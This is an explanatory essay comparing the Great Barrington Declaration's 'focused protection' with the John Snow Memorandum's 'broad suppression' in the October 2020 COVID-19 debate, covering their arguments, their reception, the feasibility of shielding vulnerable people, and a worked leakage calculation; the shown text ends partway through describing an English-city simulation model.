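# Focused protection versus broad suppression in the 2020 COVID-19 debate

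## The two statements of October 2020 and the terms they used

The Great Barrington Declaration and the John Snow Memorandum are open letters from October 2020 on how governments should respond to COVID-19. Martin Kulldorff, Sunetra Gupta and Jay Bhattacharya, who wrote the Declaration, wanted people at low risk of death to return to normal life at once while governments concentrated on protecting people at high risk. They called this focused protection. Thirty-one researchers answered in the Memorandum that no country could keep the virus away from high-risk people while it spread freely among everyone else, and that governments should keep infections low in the whole population until vaccines arrived. "Broad suppression" is a convenient name for that position because it doesn't specify which measures a government uses.

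By October 2020, the pandemic was in its tenth month. Petersen (2020) wrote in *Science and Scientific Advice in a Time of Crisis*, an editorial dated 5 October, that about a million people had died and large parts of the world were under some form of lockdown. A second wave of infections was rising across Europe as winter approached. Several vaccines were in late trials, but no Western regulator had approved one, and nobody could be sure when one would.

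### The terms

Epidemiologists describe the growth of an epidemic with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people one infected person infects. When R is 2, 100 infected people pass the virus to 200, who pass it to 400. When R is 0.8, 100 infected people pass it to 80, who pass it to 64, and the outbreak shrinks. R0 is the value of R at the start, when nobody is immune or taking precautions. R can fall below 1 because people have fewer or safer contacts, or because so many people have become immune that an infected person meets few who can still catch the virus.

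Herd immunity means that immunity alone keeps R below 1. The herd immunity threshold is the immune share of a population above which infections decline without further measures. It is usually calculated as 1 − 1/R0, so an R0 of 3 gives a threshold of two thirds. The immunity can come from vaccination or infection. *Analyzing natural herd immunity media discourse in the United Kingdom and the United States* (Zenone, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) uses "natural herd immunity" for the kind that comes from earlier infections, which was the only kind possible until a vaccine arrived.

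The infection fatality rate is the share of all infected people, diagnosed or not, who die of the infection. Because it is an average, it can hide large differences in risk. Suppose that in an invented population of 10,000, 9,500 people have a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying if they catch the virus and the other 500 have a 1 in 10 risk. If everyone caught it, about 51 people would die, 50 of them from the high-risk group. If only the low-risk people caught it, about one would die. Real populations include many people at intermediate risk, but the example shows why someone might consider managing who catches a virus as well as how many do.

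Four more terms describe what governments can do. Lockdown means legal orders to stay at home or to close premises. Shielding means reducing the contacts of high-risk people, and a government can combine it with almost any other policy. Suppression means keeping infections low, but not necessarily at zero, until a vaccine or treatment is available. Its tools include testing, tracing the contacts of infected people, isolation, masks, ventilation and limits on gatherings, with lockdown if those fail. Elimination means reducing local transmission to zero and keeping it there, as New Zealand was trying to do in 2020. A country that has achieved this treats even one local case as an emergency.

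### The Great Barrington Declaration

The American Institute for Economic Research, a libertarian think tank, hosted the meeting that produced the Declaration in Great Barrington, Massachusetts, from 1 to 4 October 2020. It invited epidemiologists, economists and journalists to discuss what it saw as an emergency created by state compulsion. The three authors signed their text on the last day. Kulldorff was a biostatistician and epidemiologist at Harvard who worked on outbreak detection and vaccine safety, Gupta was an epidemiologist and modeller at Oxford, and Bhattacharya was a physician and health economist at Stanford.

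The *Great Barrington Declaration*, around 500 words long in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's copy (2023), begins with the harms that Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya attributed to lockdowns: fewer childhood vaccinations, fewer cancer screenings, worse heart disease outcomes and worse mental health. They expected these to cause more deaths in later years, with working-class and younger people bearing most of the burden, and they called keeping students out of school a "grave injustice". They wrote that continuing such policies until a vaccine arrived would do irreparable damage.

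The Great Barrington Declaration stated that vulnerability to death from COVID-19 was more than a thousandfold higher in the old and infirm than in the young, and that for children the disease was less dangerous than many other harms, including influenza. It held that every population eventually reaches herd immunity, and that a vaccine can help with this but is not necessary. It concluded that the aim should be to minimize deaths and social harm until then. As an alternative, it proposed that people at minimal risk live normally and so "build up immunity to the virus through natural infection", while society did more to protect those at highest risk.

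In practice this meant opening schools, universities, restaurants and other businesses, resuming sport and concerts, and sending young low-risk adults back to their workplaces. The only general precautions in the Declaration are simple hygiene measures, such as hand washing and staying home when sick, which it said would lower the herd immunity threshold. (Precautions lower R, so a smaller immune share is enough to stop growth, but only while people keep taking the precautions.) For the vulnerable, it gave a few examples of protection, such as frequent testing in nursing homes and grocery deliveries for retired people. People at higher risk could take part in normal life if they wished, and the Declaration did not propose confining anyone.

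The Declaration contains no estimate of how many people would die, no age or diagnosis at which vulnerability begins, and no date for reaching herd immunity. It does not mention masks, contact tracing or lasting illness after infection. Separation is plainly hard in households where grandparents live with working adults, but the authors wrote only that a detailed list of measures could include approaches to such households. Some of these gaps are normal in an open letter, but the proposal depended on the missing list of measures. Stefan Baral, an epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins University, generally agreed that lockdowns were doing serious harm, but he declined to sign because the text did not deal with the concrete steps that vulnerable people needed, as Lenzer reported in *Covid-19* (2020), a news story for the medical journal *The BMJ*. Baral wanted any loosening to come with easier access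 to healthcare, paid leave for people affected by the disease, and housing support for those in multigenerational homes. Bhattacharya said he welcomed such criticism and hoped the letter would begin a discussion.

### The John Snow Memorandum

Alwan, Burgess and colleagues published the reply in the medical journal *The Lancet* in mid-October, under the title *Scientific consensus on the COVID-19 pandemic*. They called it the John Snow Memorandum, after the physician who in 1854 persuaded the authorities to remove the handle of a London water pump during a cholera outbreak. The 31 authors included the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and William Hanage, the virologist Florian Krammer, and Rochelle Walensky, who a few months later became director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Hanage and Kulldorff, who were on opposite sides of the dispute, both worked at Harvard.

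The Global Sepsis Alliance, a health charity that endorsed the Memorandum, reprinted it in full. The Memorandum first described the virus, which spreads through the air, especially in badly ventilated rooms, and in 2020 was moving through a population with almost no immunity. It put the infection fatality rate at several times that of seasonal influenza and added that infection could cause persistent illness even in young, previously healthy people. It was unclear how long immunity lasted. Reinfections had occurred, but nobody knew how often.

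The John Snow Memorandum called the idea of herd immunity through infection in the low-risk population "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence". It argued that uncontrolled spread among younger people would cause illness and death across the whole population and overwhelm hospitals, and it cited experience from many countries where outbreaks had not stayed within one section of society. By one count, as many as 30 percent of people in some regions were vulnerable, and the memorandum considered isolating so many for so long practically impossible and unethical. It also warned that epidemics would recur if immunity waned.

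Alwan and colleagues instead wanted to push infections down to a level at which health services could quickly find each local outbreak and contain it by testing, tracing, isolation and support for the people isolated. They argued that life could then return to near normal without general restrictions, as they said it had in Japan, Vietnam and New Zealand, until vaccines and treatments arrived "within the coming months". They wrote that the lockdowns of spring 2020 had been essential to reduce deaths and gain time, but had also damaged health and the economy, often most in countries that failed to use the time to build a working system of control. They thought some restrictions would probably have to continue in the short term to avoid further lockdowns.

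The Memorandum has its own gaps. It gives no number for "low levels" of infection, does not list the restrictions it would require or estimate their cost, and has no plan for vaccines failing or arriving late. It also does not mention the steep rise of risk with age, or schools, which Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya put near the centre of their case. Their Declaration gives the ratio between the risk of death for the old and the young but not the average risk, while the Memorandum compares the average with that of influenza but does not give the ratio. The figures are compatible, and readers need both to know how many people would die and which people.

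The two groups also agreed more than their tone suggests. Both thought lockdowns did serious harm and wanted special protection for people at high risk. Alwan and colleagues called such efforts essential, but only alongside measures for the whole population. The two groups disagreed about whether shielding high-risk people could work while infections were common among everyone else.

### The two arguments in steps

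The case for focused protection runs like this:

1. The risk of dying of COVID-19 differs steeply by age.
2. A society can protect its vulnerable members while the virus circulates among the others.
3. Infection among the others builds lasting immunity, which in time protects the vulnerable as well.
4. Restrictions on the whole population cost more than they save.

Hence people at low risk should resume normal life at once, and public health efforts should go into protecting people at high risk.

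The argument depends on every step. The age gradient shows who would benefit most from protection, but it does not show that protecting them is possible, because a 25-year-old who barely notices an infection can still pass it to someone of 80. If immunity fades quickly, vulnerable people would need shielding indefinitely. The Declaration does not use the word "lasting", but its argument depends on lasting immunity, since it treats herd immunity as an endpoint and does not mention having to reach it again. Someone who accepted everything except the claim about costs could still prefer to wait for a vaccine.

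Views of suppression also depended on how soon people expected a vaccine, since a longer wait would make the harm from suppression look greater. Mike Hulme, a Cambridge geographer and one of the co-signers, wrote in *COVID-19: The Great Barrington Declaration* that he believed even a successful vaccine would come too late to prevent enormous harm to society.

The case for broad suppression runs like this:

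1. No policy can confine the spread to people who are young and healthy.
2. Immunity after infection may not last.
3. Vaccines and treatments are only months away.
4. Controlling the spread also protects the economy, because a large epidemic disrupts work and business by itself.

Hence governments should keep infections low in the whole population until vaccines arrive.

This argument raises two objections to focused protection, either of which would be enough to defeat it. The plan fails early if spread cannot be confined to the young, with deaths among the people it was meant to save, and it fails later if immunity does not last. The argument is weaker as a case for suppression, because suppression leaves most people as susceptible as before. That case depends on a vaccine or treatment arriving while the restrictions are still bearable.

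Both groups wrote with more confidence than the evidence of October 2020 allowed. Alwan and colleagues first wrote that the duration of immunity was unclear and that there was no evidence of lasting immunity, but then described endemic spread as "the consequence of waning immunity", treating the waning as settled. The virus had been known for about ten months, so evidence of immunity lasting years could not yet exist. Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya wrote in the Declaration that protective measures were "well within the scope and capability of public health professionals", but named no place that had carried them out while infections were high.

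The claim about protection also did best in the press. Zenone and colleagues coded the statements about herd immunity in 400 British and 144 American news articles from March 2020 to January 2021. Most statements in both countries went against the herd immunity approach on whether natural herd immunity was a suitable strategy, whether lockdown did more harm, and whether hospitals would cope. But more statements said at-risk people could be protected than said they could not, by 128 to 91 in Britain and 72 to 59 in the United States. Many of the favorable statements came from government speakers, who said protection was possible in 38 of 45 statements in Britain and 24 of 25 in the United States. Public health and medical speakers said so in 1 of 12 and 0 of 11. The figures measure how often newspapers printed a view, and one much-quoted official can change them substantially. Zenone and colleagues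 judged the coverage an example of false balance.

### Unrestricted spread and permanent lockdown

Critics often described focused protection as letting the virus run free. That is close to accurate for people at low risk, who would live as they had in 2019 apart from washing their hands and staying home when sick. The difference is in how high-risk people are treated. Unrestricted spread leaves them exposed through their ordinary contacts, while under focused protection governments spend money and effort to prevent that exposure. Alwan and colleagues fairly described the proposal as an uncontrolled outbreak in the low-risk population combined with protection of the vulnerable, then disputed that the protection could work. If they were right, the two policies would produce similar death tolls, but their prediction that protection would fail needs its own evidence.

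The Declaration treated its opponents similarly when it referred to keeping current lockdown policies in place until a vaccine was available, as if the only alternative to its plan were one unbroken lockdown. Part of the trouble was that the two sides used the word "lockdown" differently. Alwan and colleagues, whose text is in the Global Sepsis Alliance reprint, used "lockdowns" for general restrictions on the population, including stay-at-home and work-from-home orders. The Declaration's website used the word more broadly. Science-Based Medicine's *Is anything about the Great Barrington Declaration even remotely relevant* (2022) quotes an answer from the Declaration's FAQ that says lockdown was continuing at the end of 2020 and includes among its evidence businesses, concert halls and churches open only at partial capacity. In that sense, a limit on restaurant tables is a form of lockdown,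 and suppression before a vaccine can hardly avoid lockdown.

On the narrower usage, a country can suppress the virus for months without a lockdown if testing, tracing and milder limits keep R at or below 1. If they do not, the government has to choose between a lockdown and a large outbreak. The Memorandum acknowledged that countries without adequate systems had faced continuing restrictions. The amount of lockdown needed for suppression therefore depends on how well a country carries out the other measures, and in October 2020 many European countries were not carrying them out well.

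### Herd immunity as a fact and as a goal

Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya differed in how they described the role of herd immunity in their plan. According to Lenzer, Kulldorff said at the Great Barrington meeting that herd immunity "is not a strategy" but a biological reality that would arrive sooner or later through infection, a vaccine or both. Bhattacharya denied that the Declaration recommended a herd immunity strategy, and said the phrase better described the existing lockdown policy. Gupta spoke more bluntly in a promotional video about letting less vulnerable people go out, get infected and build up herd immunity. She expected the virus to take about three months to sweep through the population. Kulldorff cautioned against seeking infection on purpose, but he also said that one advantage of focused protection was that communities would reach herd immunity sooner. At the end of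 August he had published an article titled *Delaying herd immunity is costing lives*.

The Declaration's wording partly supports each of them. Its stated goal is to minimise deaths and social harm, which fits Bhattacharya's account. But it also gives building up immunity as a purpose of letting low-risk people live normally, and it describes no way for vulnerable people to leave shielding safely other than herd immunity, reached with or without the help of a vaccine. The plan therefore depended on herd immunity without having it as its goal.

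Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, drew a related distinction in his witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). He wrote that modellers have to account for immunity as it accumulates, because it changes the possible course of an epidemic, but that this is not at all the same as pursuing immunity. British officials had already had trouble with this distinction in March 2020, before the two October statements. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, spoke publicly of people building up "some kind of herd immunity", and Matt Hancock, the health secretary, then insisted that herd immunity was neither the policy nor the goal, as Zenone and colleagues recount.

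### Reception

Most health authorities rejected the Declaration, while senior figures in the Trump administration liked it. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, director-general of the World Health Organization, called letting a poorly understood virus run free "simply unethical", as ContagionLive reported, and Whitty told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he had found the proposal "scientifically weak, operationally impractical and ethically difficult". In Washington, the three authors met Alex Azar, the health secretary, and Scott Atlas, an adviser to President Trump, on the day the Declaration appeared, and Atlas endorsed it. Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, wrote privately to Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease specialist, that the work of these "fringe epidemiologists" needed a "quick and devastating published take down". When the email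 became public, the *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board accused Collins of shutting down debate. Bhattacharya has headed the same agency since April 2025. Supporters cited the number of signatures, which is weak evidence because the website let anyone sign and choose a category such as scientist or doctor. Two days before the signing, John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist critical of long lockdowns, had argued in *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era* (2020) that the number of signatories should not decide scientific truth. His later paper, *Citation impact and social media visibility of Great Barrington and John Snow signatories* (Ioannidis, 2022), compared the leading signatories of both letters by citations and social media following. It found highly cited scientists on both sides and a much larger online following behind the Memorandum, which he thought might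 explain why the Memorandum looked like the dominant view. David Gorski, Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz and Gavin Yamey, who had co-written the Memorandum, published a reply alleging factual and statistical errors. Gorski, writing as Orac in *John Ioannidis vs the science Kardashian* (2022), added that one of the measures, the "Kardashian index" of followers relative to citations, had begun as a satire on citation metrics. The statistician Andrew Gelman objected more simply in *The epidemiologists and the Kardashians, and the difficulty of introducing satire* (2022) that the standing of the people who signed a letter does not show what experts in general believe.

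## Could the vulnerable be identified and kept apart?

Keeping the virus away from vulnerable people could work only if governments could tell in advance who was vulnerable, those people could avoid the virus while it was common around them, and they could keep avoiding it until the danger had passed. Identifying people at high risk was the easiest part, because age strongly predicts death from COVID-19. Keeping them away from infected people was much harder, and most of them needed other people's help to stay away.

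### Identifying the vulnerable

Smith, Yates and Ashby (2022), in *Critical weaknesses in shielding strategies for COVID-19*, gathered earlier estimates of the infection fatality rate by age for a model of an English city. The estimates were about 0.01 percent for people under 25, 0.5 to 0.9 percent for people aged 45 to 64, and as much as 12 to 15 percent for people aged 75 and over. The Declaration's claim of a more than thousandfold difference was therefore correct.

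An age limit would therefore have covered most of the people who died. In a comment under Econlib's *Tyler Cowen on the Great Barrington Declaration* (2021), the economist Don Boudreaux cited figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention showing that people aged 65 and over accounted for 81 percent of American COVID-19 deaths, those 75 and over for 59 percent, and those 85 and over for 31 percent. On those figures, a limit of 70 would have covered between 59 and 81 percent of deaths, and a limit of 60 more than 81 percent. The moderator of a later panel discussion, KFF's *What Experts Advise for Seniors Living Under the Long Shadow of Covid* (2022), put older adults' share of deaths at 88 percent. Boudreaux's figures come from a year in which people of all ages were limiting their contacts. If younger adults had gone back to normal life, more of them would have caught the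 virus, and their share of deaths would probably have been larger.

Lowering the age limit or lengthening the list of diagnoses covers more of the deaths but also many more people. England's narrowest official category, "clinically extremely vulnerable", meant people whose illnesses or treatments put them at the highest risk. Smith and colleagues put it at about 7 percent of the population, or around four million people. Anthony Fauci estimated that about 30 percent of Americans were at higher risk, and Yvonne Maldonado, an epidemiologist at Stanford, put the figure at 40 percent, or about 130 million people. The American estimates were higher because they included everyone with a condition that noticeably raised the risk.

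The definition of "vulnerable" determines how much support focused protection requires and whom it leaves exposed. If 7 percent of people are shielding, there are 13 others to shop, nurse and drive for each of them, compared with one and a half if 40 percent are shielding. A narrow definition makes the work manageable but leaves many people at moderate risk exposed. In Smith and colleagues' model, even perfect shielding of the 7 percent left nearly 50,000 deaths among everyone else in England.

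Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya didn't settle on a definition outside the Declaration either. Kulldorff had said that people under 50 should live normally unless they had a known risk factor, and that nobody over 60 should be going out to work, which left people in their fifties unclassified. *We should focus on protecting the vulnerable from COVID infection* (Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya, 2020), an article for *Newsweek*, described people in their 60s as being at moderate risk and advised younger people with diabetes or obesity to take the same precautions as somewhat older people without those conditions. This is better medical advice than a sharp cutoff, since the risk has no sharp cutoff. But a government that offers paid leave or a hotel room has to decide who qualifies, and the article gives no rule for that.

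Treating age groups differently has good theoretical support. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Targeted Lockdowns in a Multigroup SIR Model*, modeled an American epidemic among young, middle-aged and old people. They found that policies targeted by age did much better than the best uniform policy, and that most of the gain came from stricter protection of the most vulnerable. The gain depends on a government being able to impose that protection, including by locking down vulnerable people, whereas protection under the Declaration was voluntary.

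### Separation at home

In Smith and colleagues' model, which follows English figures, about 90 percent of higher-risk people live outside care homes, so most shielding had to happen in ordinary households. Surveys by Britain's Office for National Statistics in the spring and summer of 2020 found that most clinically extremely vulnerable people in England lived with someone else, some with children, and that many did not avoid contact completely. Conditions favored shielding at the time because infections were falling and much of the country was staying at home, so relatives had few chances to bring the virus back. Under focused protection, the same relatives would have returned to offices, restaurants and concerts during a large epidemic.

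Hancock, the British health secretary, rejected the Declaration in parliament partly because he thought the vulnerable could not be kept apart. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, reported his argument that many people lived in homes with several generations and that older people needed carers who lived in the community. Zenone and colleagues quoted Hanage, who co-wrote the Memorandum, complaining that the Declaration said nothing about how to do "the most important part of it".

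In the *Newsweek* article, Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya called multigenerational homes "the most formidable challenge" and proposed several arrangements. If the working-age members could work from home, the whole household could isolate together. If not, the older person could move in with an older friend or sibling while infections were high. As a last resort, the authorities could offer empty hotel rooms. In the mindbodygreen interview *An Epidemiologist On How We Can Protect Vulnerable Populations During COVID-19*, Kulldorff said that older people who lived with working-age adults had a 60 percent higher risk than those who lived with other older people. According to the *Newsweek* article, living with children added no further risk.

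Each arrangement suits only some families. Working from home does not help a household whose income comes from a warehouse, a hospital or a bus company. An older person can move in with a friend only if the friend has a spare room and is also isolating, and if the older person can manage without daily help from relatives. Someone has to pay for a hotel room, and workers from outside have to bring meals, clean, and care for people who need help with washing or medicines.

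Bhattacharya later described a smaller version of the hotel plan. If someone in a shared home had been exposed, the family could call the local health department, which would offer the older person a room for a few days. But people can pass on the coronavirus before they feel ill, so by the time a family learns of an exposure, the older person may already have caught it. Housing older people separately for the whole epidemic would avoid that problem, but it would cost far more and keep them from their families for months.

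The proposal to deliver groceries to older people was easier to carry out, and England did deliver food parcels to people on its shielding list. Critics thought the plan still underestimated the work. Science-Based Medicine's *During high transmission times, older people should be offered home delivery* asks who would have found the people who needed deliveries, taken orders from those without internet access, paid for the food, and replaced drivers who fell ill. It also notes that the Declaration website's plan for protecting high-risk groups was 880 words long, with four sentences on older people living at home. When an interviewer asked Bhattacharya about this in October 2021, he suggested free DoorDash, a commercial meal delivery service, and said the details would depend on the community. The larger limitation is that deliveries remove only the contact involved in shopping. An older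 person may still live with a bus driver and see a home carer every morning.

Under the focused protection plan, employers were to arrange duties without exposure for workers in their 60s who could not work from home. Where that was impossible, Social Security, the US public pension system, would pay for three to six months of leave, with a legal right to return to the job. This would have protected people whom the other measures mostly missed, but it would have required legislation, money and a decision about who counted as exposed. Hospitals, care homes and schools employ many people in their 60s, and would have had to replace those on leave when illness was already keeping younger staff at home.

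The authors also argued more generally that separation was feasible. They wrote that lockdowns had already "successfully" moved the risk of infection from professionals to the working class, and that moving it away from older people would be no more difficult. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because professionals lowered their risk by working from home and having goods delivered, while an older person who needs help getting dressed has to be close to the person helping. Moving risk away from older people also doesn't guarantee that fewer of them are infected. If their share of infections falls by half while total infections triple, more older people catch the virus than before.

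### Care homes

Care homes housed only about a tenth of the higher-risk people in England, but their residents were among the most likely to die, and care homes have managers who can set rules. Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya made their most specific proposals for these homes. They wanted frequent tests for staff who were not already immune, less staff rotation so that each resident met fewer carers, tests for new residents before arrival, separation of infected residents, and a ban on sending infected people to care homes. They also insisted on visits from family and friends, with every visitor tested the same day. The Declaration added that homes should use staff with acquired immunity.

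These measures are sensible, and all of them need people and supplies. Testing has to be very frequent to catch most infections. Smith and colleagues assume that an infected person is infectious for two days on average. If the period were exactly two days, even a perfect test taken once a week would fall within it less than a third of the time. Weekly testing would catch more infections if the infectious period were longer. Daily tests would catch far more than weekly ones, but each positive result takes a carer off work, so the care home needs sick pay and someone to cover the shift. Reducing rotation is hard where low wages lead carers to work at more than one home.

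Relying on immune staff had a further weakness, which follows from Gupta's own later evidence. In her witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Gupta (2023) wrote that immunity from natural exposure does not durably block infection, though protection against severe disease can last for life. If so, a carer who had recovered in spring could catch the virus again in winter and pass it to a resident while feeling well. Exempting that carer from testing, as the *Newsweek* article suggested, would make the infection harder to detect.

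Infection in care homes tended to follow infection in the surrounding community because the staff lived there. Suppose a home has 40 staff who catch the virus as often as their neighbors do. If one adult in 1,000 is infectious, the chance that at least one staff member is infectious on a given day is about 4 percent. If one adult in 50 is infectious, it is about 55 percent. Masks, tests and sick pay reduce the chance that an infectious staff member infects a resident, but the home has to prevent transmission far more often when the virus is common outside. Researchers studying American nursing homes in 2020, including the health economist Tamara Konetzka, found that the local level of infection was one of the best predictors of an outbreak.

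Gupta argues the opposite in her statement: a measure can work for an individual or an institution and still have a negligible effect on the spread through a population, so governments should have used such measures to keep the virus away from vulnerable people in hospitals and care homes. Her first claim is reasonable, because a care home can test everyone who enters, which a city cannot do. But care homes do not control how many infected people arrive, and focused protection would have deliberately increased that number, at least for some months.

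### What shielding achieved, and for how long

Wales provides the closest thing to a direct test. The EVITE Immunity study used linked health records to compare people advised to shield in 2020 with the rest of the Welsh population. Known infections were about equally common in both groups. Deaths and hospital admissions were more common among those advised to shield, as expected, because they had been chosen for being ill. The study found no clear evidence that shielding prevented infections, but it doesn't prove that shielding failed. People advised to shield took more tests, so more of their infections were detected, and many needed hospital care, where some patients caught the virus. They might have fared worse without the advice. The rest of the population was also under lockdown for much of the time, so both groups were avoiding contact. The comparison therefore can't show how well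 people would have shielded while everyone else lived normally, as the Declaration proposed.

Shielding also has to last. The Declaration's website, as quoted by Science-Based Medicine, told high-risk people that they could live normally again once herd immunity arrived, probably in three to six months under focused protection and in one to three years under general lockdowns. The *Newsweek* article said that older people were exceedingly unlikely to be able to keep up protective measures for several years. That concern was justified, and a shorter period of isolation was one of the real attractions of the plan. But three to six months is still a long time for someone who depends on daily contact, and under the plan each contact would be most dangerous during those months.

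Separation can also do harm. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report 'In Brief' summary*, which covers healthcare, describes how hospital visitor restrictions deprived vulnerable patients, including people with dementia or learning disabilities, of vital support, and how other patients died alone. These harms occurred while Britain was trying to hold infections down, so general suppression did not prevent them. But a policy that allowed more infection outside would have given hospitals and care homes more reason to keep visitors out. Same-day testing might have let more families in safely, if there had been enough tests.

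### Was protection ever properly funded?

Supporters of focused protection reply that the authorities never seriously tried it. Gupta told the Inquiry that many people had reasonably questioned how to deliver the policy, but that its critics ridiculed the idea when they should have discussed it. She thought Britain could have protected vulnerable people for a fraction of what it spent on lockdowns, though her statement contains no budget. Bhattacharya blamed "a failure of imagination on the part of public health". In another interview, about two years after the Declaration, he granted that the most legitimate criticism of focused protection was probably the question of how to do it. He said it would have been difficult anywhere without a vaccine, especially in very crowded and very poor places, but he still thought it possible.

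The complaint about neglect has some support from the other side. HeraldNet's *Herd immunity requires a vaccine or killing millions*, an opinion article by people working to shield those at high risk, accuses the Trump administration of failing to support such efforts and often hampering them. Its main example is the reopening of meatpacking plants in April 2020 without mandatory safeguards. The article also states that nobody had yet found a way to protect the vulnerable that really worked, especially while infection was spreading widely. Governments may have spent too little on protection, but spending more might still not have made open circulation safe.

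Most of the proposed measures were not new. Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz, an epidemiologist and critic of the Declaration, counted 19 policies on its website and judged that virtually every developed country had adopted 13 of them in March or April 2020. This weakens the claim that focused protection was an untried alternative. It doesn't show whether the measures were adequately funded, because a country can adopt a policy of testing care staff and then have too few tests to carry it out.

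Better evidence could settle much of this dispute. If money was the main obstacle, generous protection should have weakened the link between infection in a community and infection among its vulnerable members. Researchers could test this by comparing care homes in areas with similar infection rates, some with daily testing, full sick pay and staff who worked at a single site, and others without. If the well-equipped homes stayed almost free of the virus even where it was common, Gupta's argument would be much stronger. If their outbreaks still rose and fell with local infections, the extra money would have saved lives without making separation possible. Rich homes differ from poor ones in other ways, so the most useful comparisons would come from places that introduced the measures at different dates or by lottery. A city could have tested the household proposals by offering hotel rooms or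 paid leave to randomly chosen multigenerational families and comparing infections among their older members with those in other such families. The trial would have to continue while the virus was spreading widely, because a result from a period of low infection would be a poor guide to a winter wave.

### Lowering exposure and lowering harm

All of these measures are meant to keep vulnerable people from being exposed to the virus. Another kind of protection makes the infection less dangerous if they catch it. The number of deaths in a group equals its size times the attack rate (the share who catch the virus over the whole epidemic) times the infection fatality rate. In a group of 1,000 people with an infection fatality rate of 5 percent, the value that Smith and colleagues use for higher-risk people, 25 die if half catch the virus. Shielding that halves the attack rate prevents half of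 those deaths. A vaccine, a drug or an improvement in health that halves the fatality rate prevents just as many, without requiring anyone to live apart from their family.

Bhattacharya has since moved toward this kind of protection. In November 2025, as director of the National Institutes of Health, he and his principal deputy, Matthew Memoli, published a proposal for future pandemics in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. They want the United States to stop collecting unknown pathogens from wildlife, ranking them by danger to humans, and stockpiling vaccines and drugs against them. They argue that the pathogen that causes an outbreak will differ from those in the collection, and that the research itself could start a pandemic. Instead, they want better prevention and treatment of the diseases people already have. They argue that a physically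 active, well-fed and metabolically healthy population would cope far better with a new pathogen, and they recommend stopping smoking, controlling high blood pressure and diabetes, and walking more.

The essay does not mention nursing home tests, deliveries, hotel rooms or any other way of keeping vulnerable people from infection. Howard (2025), in *Goodbye to Focused Protection*, read it as abandoning the Declaration's central idea, and joked that the new plan was for vulnerable people to stop being vulnerable. Bhattacharya and Memoli do not say that they have given up focused protection, and a government could pursue it alongside their proposal. But their proposal avoids the difficulties of shared homes and visiting carers because it does not address exposure.

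Better general health would probably save lives in a pandemic and has benefits even without one, but it is much less certain that it could replace protection from infection. Age was by far the strongest predictor of death from COVID-19, and better health does not change a person's age. Bhattacharya and his two co-authors wrote in 2020 that conditions such as diabetes and obesity "modestly decrease survival chances", which is hard to reconcile with making metabolic health the centre of pandemic policy. According to another article at Science-Based Medicine, good health does not stop a new virus from reproducing in people who have no immunity to it. That objection is about infection more than death, since a healthy person may catch the virus and survive. Reducing obesity or heart disease in a whole country also takes years, and health departments had only weeks in early 2020.

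## How deaths depend on leaks in the protection

Shielding is never perfect, so deaths under focused protection depend on leakage, the share of normal exposure that still reaches the protected group. If shielding removes 80 percent of older people's usual contact with infected people, leakage is 20 percent. Visits from a carer, living with a grandson and a stay in hospital all add to it.

### A worked example

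The figures in this example are simple arithmetic and do not come from a published model. Suppose that R0 is 3 and nobody tries to slow the epidemic. The standard equation for the final size of an epidemic is A = 1 − e^(−R0 × A), where A is the attack rate (the share of the population infected by the end) and e is about 2.72. The solution is an attack rate of 94 percent. Infections continue well past the herd immunity threshold of two thirds because many people are still infectious when the population reaches it.

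R0 × A is 3 × 0.94, or about 2.8. This is the average number of contacts per person, over the whole epidemic, that would pass on the virus to someone still susceptible. One such contact is enough to infect a person, and about 6 percent of people happen to have none. In a protected group with leakage L, the average falls to L × 2.8, so the attack rate is:

1 − exp(−L × 3 × 0.94)

If 20 percent of the usual exposure leaks through, 43 percent of the protected group catches the virus. The share infected falls to 25 percent with 10 percent leakage and to 13 percent with 5 percent leakage. Removing four fifths of the exposure prevents only a little over half of the infections because much of that exposure would have been a second or third chance to catch the virus. Removing those extra chances makes no difference if the person catches the virus anyway.

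If a government held infections down until a vaccine arrived, and 10 percent of the population caught the virus in the meantime, focused protection would have to keep leakage below about 4 percent to do as well for the protected group. It could match a less successful suppression policy with more leakage.

The exponent multiplies the leakage by the size of the epidemic outside, so shielding works much better when general measures keep that epidemic small. If high-risk people cut their exposure to 20 percent of normal and only 10 percent of other people catch the virus, about 6 percent of the high-risk group catches it. With the same shielding in an unrestricted epidemic, 43 percent of the high-risk group catches it.

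Neufeld, Khataee and Czirok (2020) used nearly the same relationship in *Targeted adaptive isolation strategy for COVID-19 pandemic*. Their model has a low-risk majority and a vulnerable minority. Its parameter µ runs from 0 for complete isolation to 1 for no isolation, so it is equivalent to leakage. The main difference is that they multiply the exponent by the low-risk share of the population, because they ignore infections that vulnerable people cause.

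The formula leaves out spread within the protected group, which can be fast in a care home once one resident is infected. It also applies the same leakage to everyone in the group. Leakage would still average 20 percent if 60 percent of the group avoided all contact, roughly the share that British surveys found in mid-2020, and the other 40 percent kept half of their normal exposure. But only about 30 percent of the group would catch the virus, because the exposure would fall repeatedly on the same people.

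### A model of an English city

The model by Smith and colleagues is the most direct test of the idea behind focused protection. It simulates a city of one million people, 7 percent of them at higher risk, as in England. A tenth of the higher-risk people live in 192 care homes with 20, 50 or 100 residents each, and everyone else mixes at random in the community. Care home residents have contact with people in the community but not with residents of other homes.

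Each simulation starts with ten infectious people from the lower-risk group. Someone who catches the virus incubates it for five days on average, is infectious for two, and then either recovers with lifelong immunity or dies. R0 is 3. The infection fatality rate is 5 percent for higher-risk people and 0.1 percent for everyone else. Shielding starts on the first day and cuts higher-risk people's contacts by either 80 or 100 percent, while lower-risk people live normally. Shielding ends when new cases fall below 60 per 100,000 people per week, and does not restart. Smith and colleagues ran each scenario 100 times, for 600 simulated days, and averaged the results.

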